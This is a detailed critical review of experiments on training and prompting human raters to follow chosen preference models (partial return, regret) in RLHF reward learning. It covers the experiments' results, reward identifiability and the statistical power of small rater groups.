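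The trained raters and the control group answered different questions. Above each pair, the control group read "Which path do you prefer?" The partial return group read "which path has the highest score so far?", and the regret group was asked which path had the highest "biggest possible final score". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the new question as part of the training, which is reasonable if the aim is to find a combination of lessons and wording that works. But their experiment can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the question.

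For partial return, the question alone might account for much of the change. If the researchers had asked the control raters which path had the higher score so far, the raters could have added up the coins and fuel as well as anyone. The 18 practice pairs would probably have added little except speed and perhaps some resistance to looking ahead.

The lessons must have mattered more for regret, if only because nobody can answer a question about the "biggest possible final score" without knowing what it is, and the control raters had never seen the phrase. But most of them could probably have understood a plainer version, such as which van could end up with the most money.

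To separate the two, researchers would need four groups for each target model:

| | "Which path do you prefer?" | Question that names the score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | The existing control group | Missing |
| Training | Missing | The existing trained group |

The bottom-left group, trained raters who read only "Which path do you prefer?", would be the most informative one for AI developers. If these raters still apply the standard, they have adopted it as their own way of judging. If they go back to judging as the control group does, the training has taught them to answer a technical question, and they will apply the standard only when asked to. The experiment that changed only the question cannot fill the gap in the top right, because it used vaguer wordings that did not name either score.

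The new question also changes what the label records. "Which path has the highest score so far?" has a correct answer, and a rater can give it without having any opinion about which van drove better. Such a label is closer to a measurement taken for the developer than to a preference. A developer may want exactly that, but then the rater is useful only where she can measure the score better than a program could. On the grid, she had to know the value of a coin to do this. In a real project nobody has a list of such values, so the rater would have to add up her own feelings about each step. Whether people can do that after practising on coins depends partly on how well the training transfers.

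### A new game

In a follow-up experiment added to the 2026 version of the paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the training transferred to a new game. Raters took the same course in the delivery game, then learned a second game, in which a spaceship crosses a grid to reach Earth, and labelled 50 pairs from it. The reward for arrival was still +50, but the other rewards were new: −5 instead of −1 for an ordinary cell, −15 for an asteroid field, +3 for a gold nugget, −1 for a piece of space junk, and −100 for the worst ending. The control group learned both games but was taught no rule for choosing.

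Partial return training carried over very well, but regret training did not carry over. The table shows these results alongside those of the earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Target model | Accuracy, control group | Accuracy, steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
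| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Regret raters had much more work to do in the new game than partial return raters. In a space version of the coin example, one ship flies three cells towards Earth and the other loops through three nuggets. A partial return rater only has to add up points using the new values. The first ship has scored −15 and the second −6, so she picks the second. A regret rater has to add up the same points and then work out what each ship can still earn. The first is three moves from Earth and the second is seven, so, losing 5 points a move, they can still earn 35 and 15. Their highest possible final scores are 20 and 9, so she picks the first. If there are asteroids in the way, she also has to find the route that loses the fewest points from each ship's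 position, on a map she has only just seen.

For partial return, then, raters mostly carried over the instruction to ignore the future. It is useful to know that people can apply such an instruction in a setting that looks quite different. But the new game, like the delivery game, was a grid in which an agent moves one cell at a time and every object has a value. Raters only had to replace some numbers, whereas a rater who moves from the delivery game to judging a long conversation with a chatbot would have to decide what counts as a reward.

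### Why did regret training not carry over?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired, because these raters had to learn one game, a fairly demanding calculation and then another game before the real task began. They cite a survey that raters filled in afterwards, with answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial return group did (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 means "very difficult") and rated its own ability to work out the score lower (4.6 against 6.0, where 7 means "very good"). In the same-game experiment, where regret training did have an effect, neither answer differed significantly between the groups.

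The answers on focus are weak evidence for fatigue. A mean of 2.4 is still close to the "very easy" end of the scale, so most of these raters either did not feel very tired or did not report it. The survey also compares the regret group with the partial return group, but the result that needs explaining is that the regret group did no better than the control group. Tired people should also make more mistakes, and the regret group made about as many as the control group. If fatigue is the whole explanation, it must have cancelled the benefit of the training almost exactly.

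The answers on ability are more informative, but they suggest difficulty more than tiredness. Perhaps the raters could not plan routes on the new map well enough to do the calculation, gave up on it, and judged by eye as the control group did. Or perhaps they kept calculating and made errors that a quick look would have avoided. A researcher could fairly easily test whether tiredness or difficulty was the cause. A night's rest between the course and the labelling should restore the effect if the raters were tired, and more practice on the new map should restore it if the calculation was too hard.

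The researchers' other explanation is that raters had little left to learn. In the new game, the control group's labels already matched regret on 72.9% of pairs. Trained raters in the delivery game had reached only 75.4%. If that is roughly the practical limit, training could have improved only about one label in 40, and an experiment with ten raters in each group would have almost no chance of detecting so small a change. This explanation also accounts for the modest effect of regret training in the original game, which fatigue from learning a second game can't explain.

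Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues support this claim by saying that the control group's labels fitted regret more closely than the trained group's labels fitted partial return. That comparison seems to rest on cross-entropy loss. Accuracy was higher for the trained group under partial return (86.3%) than for the control group under regret (72.9%). Neither comparison shows how much closer the labels could have come to each rule, because nobody has worked out the highest score that a perfect follower of each rule could get on these pairs. Counting the ties in the published data would give that score.

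The high starting level seems to be the main explanation, though the difficulty of the sums may also have contributed. The training may still have had some effect in the new game, since reward functions fitted to the trained group's labels were better than those fitted to the control group's.

### Other ways to teach regret

If untrained people already judge roughly by regret, teaching them to calculate it may be the wrong approach. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues raise this possibility, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They suggest that a course could train raters' intuition for good decisions and leave out the arithmetic, but they have not tried it. Such a course might consist only of pairs with feedback, many more than twelve, from which raters gradually learn to sense wasted moves. It would also work where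 nobody can write down the calculation, provided that somebody knows the right answers to the practice pairs.

Another approach is to teach raters about the agent. The biggest possible final score assumes that a perfect driver takes over when the clip ends, but the agent trained on the labels may be far from perfect. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), learning from regret-based labels works well only if raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities are accurate. The paper suggests telling raters about known limitations before they start, such as a vehicle that can't turn sharply. It also suggests alternating between collecting labels and training the agent, and showing raters examples of the agent's current behaviour in between so that they can update their expectations.

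In the delivery game, this would change which labels count as correct. A van that stops just below the goal has done better if the driver can turn north than if it has to go around the block first. Raters trained with the original course would ignore this difference, because the course taught them to assume the best possible route. Showing them how the agent drives would give them a more realistic idea of what it can still earn, and they could learn this by watching. An explanation of the agent's limitations would be harder for them to follow. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* concedes that this approach depends on whether raters can understand the information, which may take technical expertise.

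### Did the raters agree with the rule?

After the task, the researchers reminded raters of the rule they had learned and asked how often they had agreed with it, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). In the same-game experiment, the mean was 6.3 for the regret group and 4.2 for the partial return group. In the new game, the means were 6.6 and 4.8. The true level of agreement with the partial return rule could be even lower, because people who have just spent half an hour on a paid course may be reluctant to criticise it. The raters did not seem to dislike the course itself. When they were asked how helpful the explanations had been for their own decisions, the partial return group gave a mean of 5.8 and the regret group 6.4.

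The partial return group changed its labels by far the most but agreed with its rule only about half the time. This supports the researchers' claim that the course changed how raters expressed their judgments without changing their underlying goals. If it had persuaded raters that only the money earned on screen matters, they should have agreed with the rule more often. They seem to have understood and applied the rule while still thinking that the better driver was often in the clip it didn't favor.

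The training removed the raters' private opinions from the labels, along with the information those opinions contained about where the van was heading. A developer who assumes partial return might still be satisfied, because the labels fit the formula. But raters who disagree with a standard have a reason to drift away from it, particularly if nobody can check their answers. They had little opportunity to drift in these experiments, because they labelled only 50 pairs, soon after the last round of feedback, and the question above every pair more or less repeated the rule. A commercial rater may label thousands of outputs over several months. To test whether the training lasts, researchers would have to bring the same raters back after a few weeks and give them new pairs without repeating the course.

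## Does changing only the question make raters follow a chosen preference model?

Training raters takes time and requires a target preference model that someone can explain to them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that even partial return may be hard to grasp for people comparing language model outputs. They therefore tried a much easier method, changing only the question that raters read above each pair of clips.

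Every rater in this experiment took the same short course as the control group in the training experiment, without a rule for choosing between clips. She then labelled 50 pairs under one of three questions, which the researchers assigned at random:

| Question | Target model | What raters should attend to |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | None (control group) | Whatever they would normally consider |
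| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Only the reward inside the clip |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | How far the driving falls short of the best possible |

In the coin example, one van collects the coins and breaks even, while the other loses 3. A rater who thinks about immediate outcomes should therefore choose the first van, but one who thinks about decision-making should notice that it ends up further from the goal than it began, and choose the second.

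The researchers wanted ten raters in each of the three groups. They could not find a tenth person for the regret question who passed the comprehension test, and they worried that the pool of available people might have changed in the meantime, so they kept all three groups at nine.

### How the researchers chose the wordings

The authors chose the questions by voting among themselves. They all proposed questions, the first author picked the three most appealing for each model, and everyone ranked those three.

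For partial return, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" won with 60%. The other candidates were questions about which path would be better if the task stopped there, and which looked better if raters considered only what happened during the clip. For regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" won with 80%. The other candidates were the same question with "shows" instead of "reflects", and a question about which path an expert would be more likely to take. The researchers do not report testing any of the candidates on raters first.

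The researchers may not have used the best question for partial return, which would ask raters to suppose that the task ends when the clip does. The van could then earn nothing more, so its final position would have no value, and partial return would be the right standard even for someone who normally looks ahead. "Immediate outcomes" is shorter, but raters can interpret it in more than one way. If the van has moved three cells closer to the goal, some raters could reasonably count that as an immediate outcome. The researchers knew the formulas well, which probably made it harder for them to guess how someone who had never heard of partial return would read the phrase.

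The vote on regret offered little choice, since two of the three candidates differ only in the verb. The question about an expert might have worked differently, because raters could imagine a person instead of assessing an abstract quality.

### Results on the usual grid

The table shows how often labels matched each target model, along with the p-value for the difference in loss. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the question had no effect.)

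| Target model | Accuracy, control group | Accuracy, changed question | Test of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | p < 0.05 |
| Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | p = 0.685 |

The question about immediate outcomes had a moderate effect, adding about five matching labels per rater in a session of 50. But plots of the labels suggest that the van's final position still influenced these raters, whereas raters trained on partial return had largely learned to ignore it.

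The question about decision-making had no visible effect on how often raters followed regret. Accuracy fell by about one point, which is roughly half a label per rater, and the loss was only slightly lower than in the control group. (The paper's summary table marks the accuracy result as a non-significant improvement, but the detailed figures show this small decline.)

The decision-making group's labels also fit partial return better than the control group's did, and nearly as well as those of the group that the researchers steered towards partial return. This is odd, because a question about good decisions gives people no obvious reason to count coins. More likely, the slightly unusual question made raters more careful, which would lower the loss under both models. The paper does not report this group's accuracy under partial return, which might help settle this.

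The regret question may have failed because raters were already doing roughly what it asked. Many people probably take "Which path do you prefer?" to mean something like "Which van is driven better?" Even raters trained on regret matched the regret model on only 75.4% of pairs, so the question could perhaps have improved agreement by only five or six points.

Another difficulty is that "better decision-making" depends on what the rater thinks the driver can do. In an experiment reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, people compared 15 random pairs of videos from a driving simulator. Priming them to hold different beliefs about the driver's abilities significantly changed their preferences. If a question asks about decisions without describing the driver, each rater has to rely on their own beliefs about the driver.

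The researchers discarded data from 33 of the 60 participants for poor comprehension or inattention. They removed 11 of 20 from the control group, 9 of 18 from the partial return group and 13 of 22 from the regret group. These shares are fairly similar, so the exclusions are less likely to bias the comparison between groups than in the training experiment, where the regret group lost almost nobody. But the 27 remaining raters were the more attentive ones. Someone who hardly reads the question can't respond to a change in it, so a developer who keeps everybody's labels would probably see a smaller effect.

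### A grid with random tunnels

In a follow-up, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the grid so that regret and change in expected return would no longer coincide. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of a randomly chosen other tunnel at no extra cost. On the map that raters judged, the van should enter either of the two tunnels on the left but avoid the two on the right.

Suppose a van next to a tunnel could still make 44 in total if it drove well. Entering the tunnel subtracts 1 from its total and leads to one of three equally likely exits, from which the van could still make 48, 38 or 34, an average of 40. Entering is therefore worth 39 on average, so the decision has a regret of 5. But if the van comes out at the best exit, its change in expected return is −1 + 48 − 44 = 3.

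Suppose a rater compares this lucky van with one that drives one cell along the best route and scores 0 on both measures. If she follows regret, she picks the lucky van with probability less than 0.01. If she follows change in expected return, she picks it with probability 0.95.

Each group had ten raters. The control group and the regret group read the same questions as before. A third group read "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant this question to elicit preferences based on change in expected return, with raters considering both the reward inside the clip and where the van ends up. They do not say how they chose the wording.

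Neither question produced a significant shift towards its target model. Accuracy under the change in expected return model was 67.8% in the control group and 69.4% in the group whose question included "start with". Accuracy under the regret model was 65.9% in the control group and 61.2% in the group whose question mentioned decision-making. Losses under the target models were slightly lower than in the control group, but not significantly (p = 0.876 for change in expected return and p = 0.412 for regret).

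The decision-making question lowered both the loss and the accuracy. This can happen if raters disagree with the model more often on close pairs, where a mismatch adds little loss, and less often on pairs with a large lead. It could also be noise. Accuracy under regret fell slightly in both experiments that used this question, so there is no sign that it makes people choose the better-driven van more often.

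### A shift towards a different model

The "start with" question had one significant effect. It moved labels closer to the *regret* model, which the researchers had not intended. The main text gives p < 0.05 for this shift and the appendix gives p < 0.01.

Raters may have read the question differently than the researchers intended. The researchers seem to have expected raters to look at the end of each clip and choose the position they would rather continue from. But "Which path do you prefer to start with?" can also mean "Which would you choose as your opening moves?" A rater who reads it this way imagines herself at the start, before the tunnel has sent the van anywhere, and judges whether going in is a good bet. This is close to what regret measures. Nobody interviewed the raters, so this explanation is a guess.

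The "start with" group had the lowest loss under both models, so another possible explanation, as on the usual grid, is that its raters answered more carefully. The two models also agree whenever neither van enters a tunnel, which was probably true of most pairs if the clips again consisted mainly of random moves. On those pairs, a shift towards one model is equally a shift towards the other. A significant shift towards regret and a non-significant shift towards change in expected return don't show that raters moved further towards regret.

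The test itself also looks fragile. For each pair of clips, the researchers compared the probabilities that the regret model gave to the two groups' labels. They calculated each group's probabilities with the scaling constant that best fit its labels. If both groups have the same constant, any pair on which they chose the same clip gets equal probabilities and drops out of the test.

The published statistics for the two intended shifts imply that about 118 and 142 pairs counted toward them, which is plausible if these were the pairs on which the groups disagreed. The statistic for the unintended shift requires about 350 pairs, most likely because the two groups had different constants, so even identical labels received different probabilities.

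About two thirds of the control group's labels match the regret model. If the other group's labels are similar, using a slightly larger constant for that group will raise the probability of most of its labels. The test can then give a significant result even if the two groups chose almost the same clips. The direction of the shift doesn't depend on this problem, since the "start with" group fit regret better than the control group at every positive constant the researchers tried. But the p-value may greatly overstate the evidence. Rerunning the test on the published labels with one constant for both groups would be a fairly quick check.

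Even if the effect turns out to be weak, this result is a reason to test a wording against rival models as well as its target. A developer who had checked only change in expected return would have found p = 0.876 and concluded that the question had no effect. If raters had started to judge by regret, she would then have interpreted their labels with the wrong formula. The test needs enough pairs for which the models predict different choices, which on this grid means clips where a van has good or bad luck in a tunnel.

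### Wording compared with training

For partial return, the new question had almost half the effect of training. For regret, only training raised accuracy.

| Target model | Change in accuracy with training | Change in accuracy with a new question |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | +21.8 points | +10.4 points |
| Regret | +6.6 points | −1.2 points |

The new question was also cheaper, because the researchers paid raters $3.75 instead of $7.50 for the shorter session. This saving would matter less in a commercial project, where a rater could take the course once and then label thousands of outputs.

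These figures come from separate experiments with different raters, nine per group in one and ten in the other. The two control groups had the same instructions and question, and their accuracies were within about one point of each other under both models, so the starting points were at least similar. The exclusions differed, however, because the researchers removed so few people from the group trained on regret.

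The larger problem is that the trained raters also read a question that named their score, so the table compares untrained raters who read a vague question with trained raters who read a precise one. If the precise question caused most of the effect for partial return, the results from the researchers' vaguer wordings underestimate how much a question can influence raters.

Most real projects have no score to name, though, so developers have to rely on phrases like "immediate outcomes", which raters must interpret for themselves.

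### What a pretest would add

Cognitive interviews are a standard way for survey researchers to find out how people understand a question. The respondent explains her thinking as she answers, and the interviewer asks what the words meant to her. Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Cognitive Interviewing* describes the purpose as checking whether respondents understand the question as the researcher intended. US federal statistical agencies use the method frequently, according to CDC's *Cognitive Interviewing*.

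In the tunnel experiment, an interviewer could have shown a rater the lucky van and asked, "Would your answer change if the tunnel had sent it somewhere worse?" A rater who follows regret should say no, because the decision to enter would have been just as bad, while one who follows change in expected return should say yes. On the usual grid, the interviewer could have asked whether being nearer the goal counts as an immediate outcome.

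Looking more closely at the labels often won't reveal that a rater has misread the question, since a rater who misreads it the same way every time will answer repeated items consistently. To find such misreadings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters and statistically comparing how different groups respond to the same items. They also point out that the remedy depends on why raters disagree. If raters have different values, a developer might want a system that adapts to each of them, but if they have read the question differently, she should rewrite it.

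A few cognitive interviews can miss most of the problems in a set of survey questions. In *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings*, Blair, Conrad and colleagues (2006) deliberately damaged 60 survey questions so that each would cause at least one problem. Ten interviewers then held 90 interviews, which revealed 210 different problems. Random samples of five of these interviews revealed 46 problems on average, samples of 15 revealed 93 and samples of 50 revealed 169. More than 70% of the problems had at most a one in four chance of appearing in a sample of five, although the most serious ones tended to appear sooner.

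Small pretests may work better than these figures suggest when a developer has only one question to test, because she mainly needs to find misreadings common enough to affect the labels, not every flaw in a long questionnaire. If 30% of raters misread a question, and an interview with any of them would reveal it, five interviews will find the problem with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. For a misreading shared by 10% of raters, the probability is 0.41 with five interviews and 0.79 with 15. So even a few interviews would have had a good chance of revealing a misreading common enough to shift a whole group's labels.

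In an interview, a rater who chose a clip by eye may invent a reason for her choice, and thinking aloud may make her more careful than she would be in the real task. Researchers would still need to test the corrected question on new raters and compare their labels with a control group's.

They should also test several paraphrases. With one wording per target model, we can't tell whether the 10-point gain for partial return came from the idea of ignoring the future or from the words "immediate outcomes". They already had three candidate questions for each model, so they could have assigned a separate group of raters to each. If all three questions for partial return had shifted labels by a similar amount, the idea would probably be responsible. If only one had worked, the effect would depend on its wording, and a developer could not expect her own version to have the same effect.

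Two candidate questions for regret, "Which path shows better decision-making?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?", mean practically the same thing. Any difference in accuracy between the groups asked these questions would therefore have given a rough idea of how much accuracy varies between small groups for reasons unrelated to the question.

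## Do the shifted labels teach a better reward function?

A developer steers raters in the hope that labels which match the fitting program's assumptions will produce a reward function closer to what people want, and so a better agent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in all five experiments by fitting reward functions to each group's labels and checking how well a van (or spaceship) would perform if it maximised those functions.

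### How the test works

The researchers first cut the datasets within an experiment down to the size of the smallest one. This left 1,793 labels per group in the on-screen experiment, 473 in the training experiment and 434 in the question experiment. They then went through these steps:

1. Divide a group's labels at random into equal parts, from one large part to many small ones.
2. Fit a reward function to each part, assuming the target model. The program knows which features of the map matter, such as coins and brick roads, and only has to find a weight for each.
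3. Compute the best policy under the fitted rewards. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.)
4. Work out how much this policy earns on average under the *true* rewards, and place it on a scale from random driving to perfect driving:

   score = (policy's return − random return) / (best return − random return)

5. Count the share of parts that score above 0.9, which the researchers call near-optimal, and repeat the whole procedure with ten different random divisions.

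The control group's labels go through the same program with the same assumed model, so only the labels should differ.

The score measures how well the van drives, not how accurate the weights are. A program that values a coin at 0.8 instead of 1 may still choose the same routes, but a small error can be disastrous if it makes never finishing more rewarding than finishing.

### Results

| Experiment | Target model | Did labels fit the target better? | Learned driving, compared with control |
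|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | **Worse** |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | No | Better |
| Question, usual grid | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Question, usual grid | Regret | No clear change | Better |
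| Question, tunnels | Change in expected return | No clear change | Better |
| Question, tunnels | Regret | No clear change | Mixed |

Learning improved in eight of the ten comparisons, including five of the six where the labels clearly fit the target model better and three of the four where they didn't. On this evidence, knowing that an intervention raised conformance helps very little in predicting whether it improved learning.

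The evidence in the last column is also weaker than it looks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the results by eye from curves, without significance tests. The ten random divisions reshuffle the same labels from the same raters, so they aren't ten independent results. In the mixed case, the question about decision-making helped when the labels were divided into larger parts, but made no difference or did harm when the parts were smaller.

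According to the paper's conclusion, all the training interventions led to better-aligned reward functions. This contradicts the paper's summary table, which marks partial return training in the same game as a failure. That failure deserves more attention than the conclusion gives it, because the training itself worked so well, raising accuracy under partial return by almost 22 points.

### Why better-fitting labels taught worse driving

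The authors blame a weakness of the partial return model that Knox and colleagues had described in 2022. Suppose we add a constant c to the reward for every step. For two segments of n steps each,

new partial return = old partial return + nc

new difference = (return of A + nc) − (return of B + nc) = return of A − return of B

The constant cancels, so every label has the same probability as before. The fitting program therefore can't distinguish the true rewards from the shifted ones, however many labels it has.

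The best policy does depend on the constant if the agent can influence how long the episode lasts. Adding 2 to every reward on the delivery grid turns the loss of 1 on ordinary road into a gain of 1, and the van does best by driving around forever. In the coin example, a much smaller shift is enough, because a coin cancels the loss from the road and the van can go back and forth between two neighbouring coins for a net reward of 0. If the program overestimates every reward by 0.1, each of these moves earns 0.1. The researchers discount later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so going back and forth forever is worth 0.1/0.001 = 100, about twice the prize for reaching the destination.

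Segments that end early can solve the problem. If B finishes after m steps and receives nothing afterwards, the constant changes the difference by (n − m)c, so the labels contain some information about the constant. The clearest case is a pair of clips that Knox and colleagues designed for this purpose. Both show the same arrival at the destination, but one omits the first move or two. Their partial returns differ only by the reward for the missing moves, so the label directly shows whether moving costs money.

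Pairs with early endings mattered a lot in the 2022 study. Trained on only the first 1,437 labels, which included no such pairs, the partial return program always learned to drive worse than random, while the regret program was always near-optimal. After the researchers added a few hundred labels on such pairs, both programs were near-optimal when trained on any part of the data with about 180 labels or more.

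The researchers used mostly random moves in the training experiment to imitate a realistic project, and apparently too few of the 72 pairs with an early ending showed a van reaching the destination. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that the program needs both good and bad early endings. When a van hits a sheep early, raters prefer the other clip, which has more moves, and the program can partly fit this preference by treating moves as good. When a van reaches the destination early, raters prefer that clip, which has fewer moves, and this preference suggests that moves are bad. A dataset with many sheep collisions and few arrivals would therefore push the program towards rewarding endless driving.

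To test their explanation, the authors added 50 pairs in which one van reaches the destination early and the other doesn't finish. They computed the labels from the true rewards instead of asking people. The partial return program then reached near-optimal driving more often for all three groups and at every dataset size, while the regret program performed about as before. So the lack of such pairs was at least part of the problem.

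This doesn't explain why the trained group did worse than the *control* group, because both groups had labelled the same pairs and the constant was equally undetectable in both datasets.

### Regret labels in a partial return program

The program that assumes partial return did best on labels from raters who had been trained to follow regret instead. The authors suggest that the program may be learning each action's regret, with its sign reversed, rather than a reward, a fairly harmless misreading that Knox and colleagues described in 2023.

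Knox and colleagues had tested how much harm the misreading does, using artificial raters who followed regret. They compared an agent that treats the learned numbers as rewards and plans ahead with one that simply takes the action with the highest number. In 1,080 runs on small grids, the two performed differently in only 75. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better by looking at loops, which are routes that return to where they started, and finding the highest total under the learned numbers. If that total is positive, the planning agent repeats the loop forever. If it is negative, the agent heads for an ending, even where it would do better to carry on.

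Agents learned faster from these misread numbers than from the true rewards, because the number for an action already reflects its later consequences. But Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that partial return is a safe assumption.

Their theory fits the 2026 result only loosely. Adding a constant to the learned numbers doesn't change the probability of regret-based labels either, so these labels still have the original problem. The program on the delivery grid also had only a handful of weights for things like coins and roads, so it could not store the regret of every move from every cell.

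A simpler explanation may be that regret-based labels made coins look less valuable. In the coin example, a rater who follows regret picks the van that collects no coins, and the program can account for her choice by lowering the coins' value. Suppose it learns a value of 0.5 and also overestimates every reward by 0.1. Each move between two neighbouring coins then has a reward of -0.4, so the van gains nothing by staying. If the program has learned the correct value of 1 from a partial return rater, the same overestimate keeps the van there forever. On this account, undervaluing the coins happened to offset the overestimated rewards, and training the raters removed that protection. This is a guess, but anyone could check it by comparing the weights the program learns from each group's published labels.

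This explanation would also fit the other results for partial return. The question about immediate outcomes only partly shifted the labels, so much of the protection would have remained. In the space game, even a cell with a gold nugget takes away 2 points, so a small overestimate doesn't make circling increase the score.

The on-screen experiment supports partial return less strongly than the table suggests. Because the two groups had different mixes of pairs, a sample of 1,793 labels would include about 830 pairs with early endings in the partial return group but 375 in the control group. The partial return program needs these pairs, so the extra ones could have improved its driving even if the on-screen figures had not influenced anyone's choices.

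### Better driving without better conformance

In the space game, regret training improved reward learning even though it did not improve conformance. The question about decision-making produced the same pattern on the usual grid.

Conformance measures cover all the labels, but the best policy may depend on a few of them. A label that picks the worse of two nearly equal routes does little harm, while one that makes the learned penalty for an asteroid field too small can send the ship the wrong way from many cells. The trained raters might have made as many mistakes as the control group but less damaging ones. The cut-off at 0.9 can exaggerate this effect, because a slight change in one weight may move a policy from 0.88 to 0.92 and turn a failure into a success.

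Chance explains the result at least as well. With about ten raters per group, one or two people who understood the game unusually well could raise the whole curve. Without a test that treats raters as the unit of analysis, we can't tell these possibilities apart or take the result as evidence that regret training transfers.

### What a preference model can recover

Labels that follow a preference model help only if the program can recover the rewards from those labels on the available pairs. Knox and colleagues call a model *identifiable* if unlimited labels on all possible pairs would be enough to recover rewards with the same best policies as the true ones. They proved in 2022 that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial return model generally is not.

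The proof for regret relies on regret never being negative. Segments containing only best actions have zero regret, so they rank highest in the full set of comparisons, and their actions identify every best policy. If adding a constant changes which actions are best, it also changes the labels, so the program can detect the change.

Training raters to follow partial return more consistently can also remove information about the reward function. In the earlier choice between a safe option and a gamble that wins 9 or loses 10, suppose the prize might instead be 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11, but a rater who follows partial return without error gives the same labels in both cases, preferring the winning clip to the safe one and the safe one to the losing one. If she made more mistakes on closer comparisons, we could infer the size of the prize from her error rate, but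 training her to be perfectly consistent would remove those mistakes. A perfectly consistent rater who follows regret gives labels that distinguish the two prizes, because she prefers the gamble, win or lose, exactly when it is worth taking.

The two models also differ when raters follow them perfectly. Knox and colleagues generated artificial labels from each model on 100 random delivery grids, then fitted rewards with the same model that produced the labels. The regret model led to near-optimal driving on more grids at every dataset size. Even if training made people follow partial return perfectly, their labels would therefore be less useful than regret labels, at least on grids like these.

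The drawback of regret is that computing it requires the best policy under every set of rewards considered during fitting. On the delivery grid, the researchers approximated this with 70 policies they had worked out in advance. Sensible policies for a language model are harder to list, which is a large part of the appeal of partial return.

The constant is harmless for single chatbot replies, since each reply receives one score and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which reply is best. It matters when an agent decides when a task is finished and the developer adds up its rewards over the steps. In that case, a constant that can't be inferred from the labels may determine whether the agent stops too early or keeps working for no reason.

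A developer can check for this problem before hiring raters. She can invent a plausible reward function, have a program label her planned pairs according to the target model, and see whether the fitting program recovers rewards that lead to good behaviour. If the fitting program fails even with these perfect labels, she needs different pairs or a different model, and training raters to imitate the labels more closely is unlikely to help.

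## What can a study with ten raters per group show?

In their training and question experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had nine or ten raters in each group, and each rater labelled about 50 pairs. The paper's significance tests treat each of the nearly 500 labels per group as a separate piece of evidence. But the researchers randomly assigned raters to the groups, not individual labels, so all of a rater's labels are in the same group and are affected by the same habits and misunderstandings.

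Suppose nine of the ten raters in a trained group each match the target model on 80% of pairs, while the tenth clicks at random and matches it on 50%. She lowers the group's accuracy by 3 points. If chance had put her in the control group instead, the gap between the groups would have been about 6 points wider, even though the training worked just as well. Adding more raters would reduce her effect on the average, but collecting more labels from the same raters would not, because she would keep clicking at random.

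### How much information do 500 labels contain?

Each label scores 1 if it matches the target model and 0 if it doesn't. With an accuracy of 70%, the variance of one score, σ², is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of this variance that comes from differences between raters, and also the correlation between two scores from the same rater.

To find the variance of a rater's total over m labels, we add the m variances and the covariances between all m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different labels, each equal to ICC × σ²:

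variance of total = mσ² + m(m − 1) × ICC × σ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

If the labels were independent, the variance would be just mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative. With 50 labels per rater and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so 500 labels are as informative as about 145 independent ones. With an ICC of 0.10, the design effect is 5.9, and the same 500 labels are as informative as about 85.

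These ICC values are assumptions, since the paper doesn't report any. An ICC of 0.05 means that raters' underlying accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so most raters are between 60% and 80% accurate. For an ICC of 0.10, the standard deviation is about 14 points. Neither value seems extreme for a game in which some people plan routes carefully and others judge by eye.

The control groups of the training and question experiments were only 1.1 points apart in accuracy under regret. We would expect a gap that small about one time in six with an ICC of 0.05 and a little more than one time in four with independent labels, so it is very weak evidence that raters differ less than an ICC of 0.05 implies. Calculating each rater's accuracy from the published labels would give a better estimate. With 50 labels each, chance alone should give a standard deviation of about 6.5 points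 between raters, and anything much above that would point to real differences.

The smallest shift that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, is roughly

smallest shift = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.21 / effective labels per group)

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the power. If the 500 labels were independent, this would be about 8 points. It rises to 15 points with an ICC of 0.05 and to 20 points with an ICC of 0.10. Having so few raters makes matters slightly worse, because the study also has to estimate how much raters vary. Allowing for that with a t-test on 20 rater averages raises the two figures to about 16 and 21.

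Turning the formula around gives the number of raters needed in each group, at 50 labels each:

| Shift to detect | Independent labels | ICC 0.05 | ICC 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 7 | 23 | 39 |
| 5 points | 27 | 91 | 155 |

A test that ignores the clustering also gives too many false positives. If training had no effect, a nominal 5% test on the labels would give a significant result about 29% of the time with an ICC of 0.05, and about 42% of the time with an ICC of 0.10.

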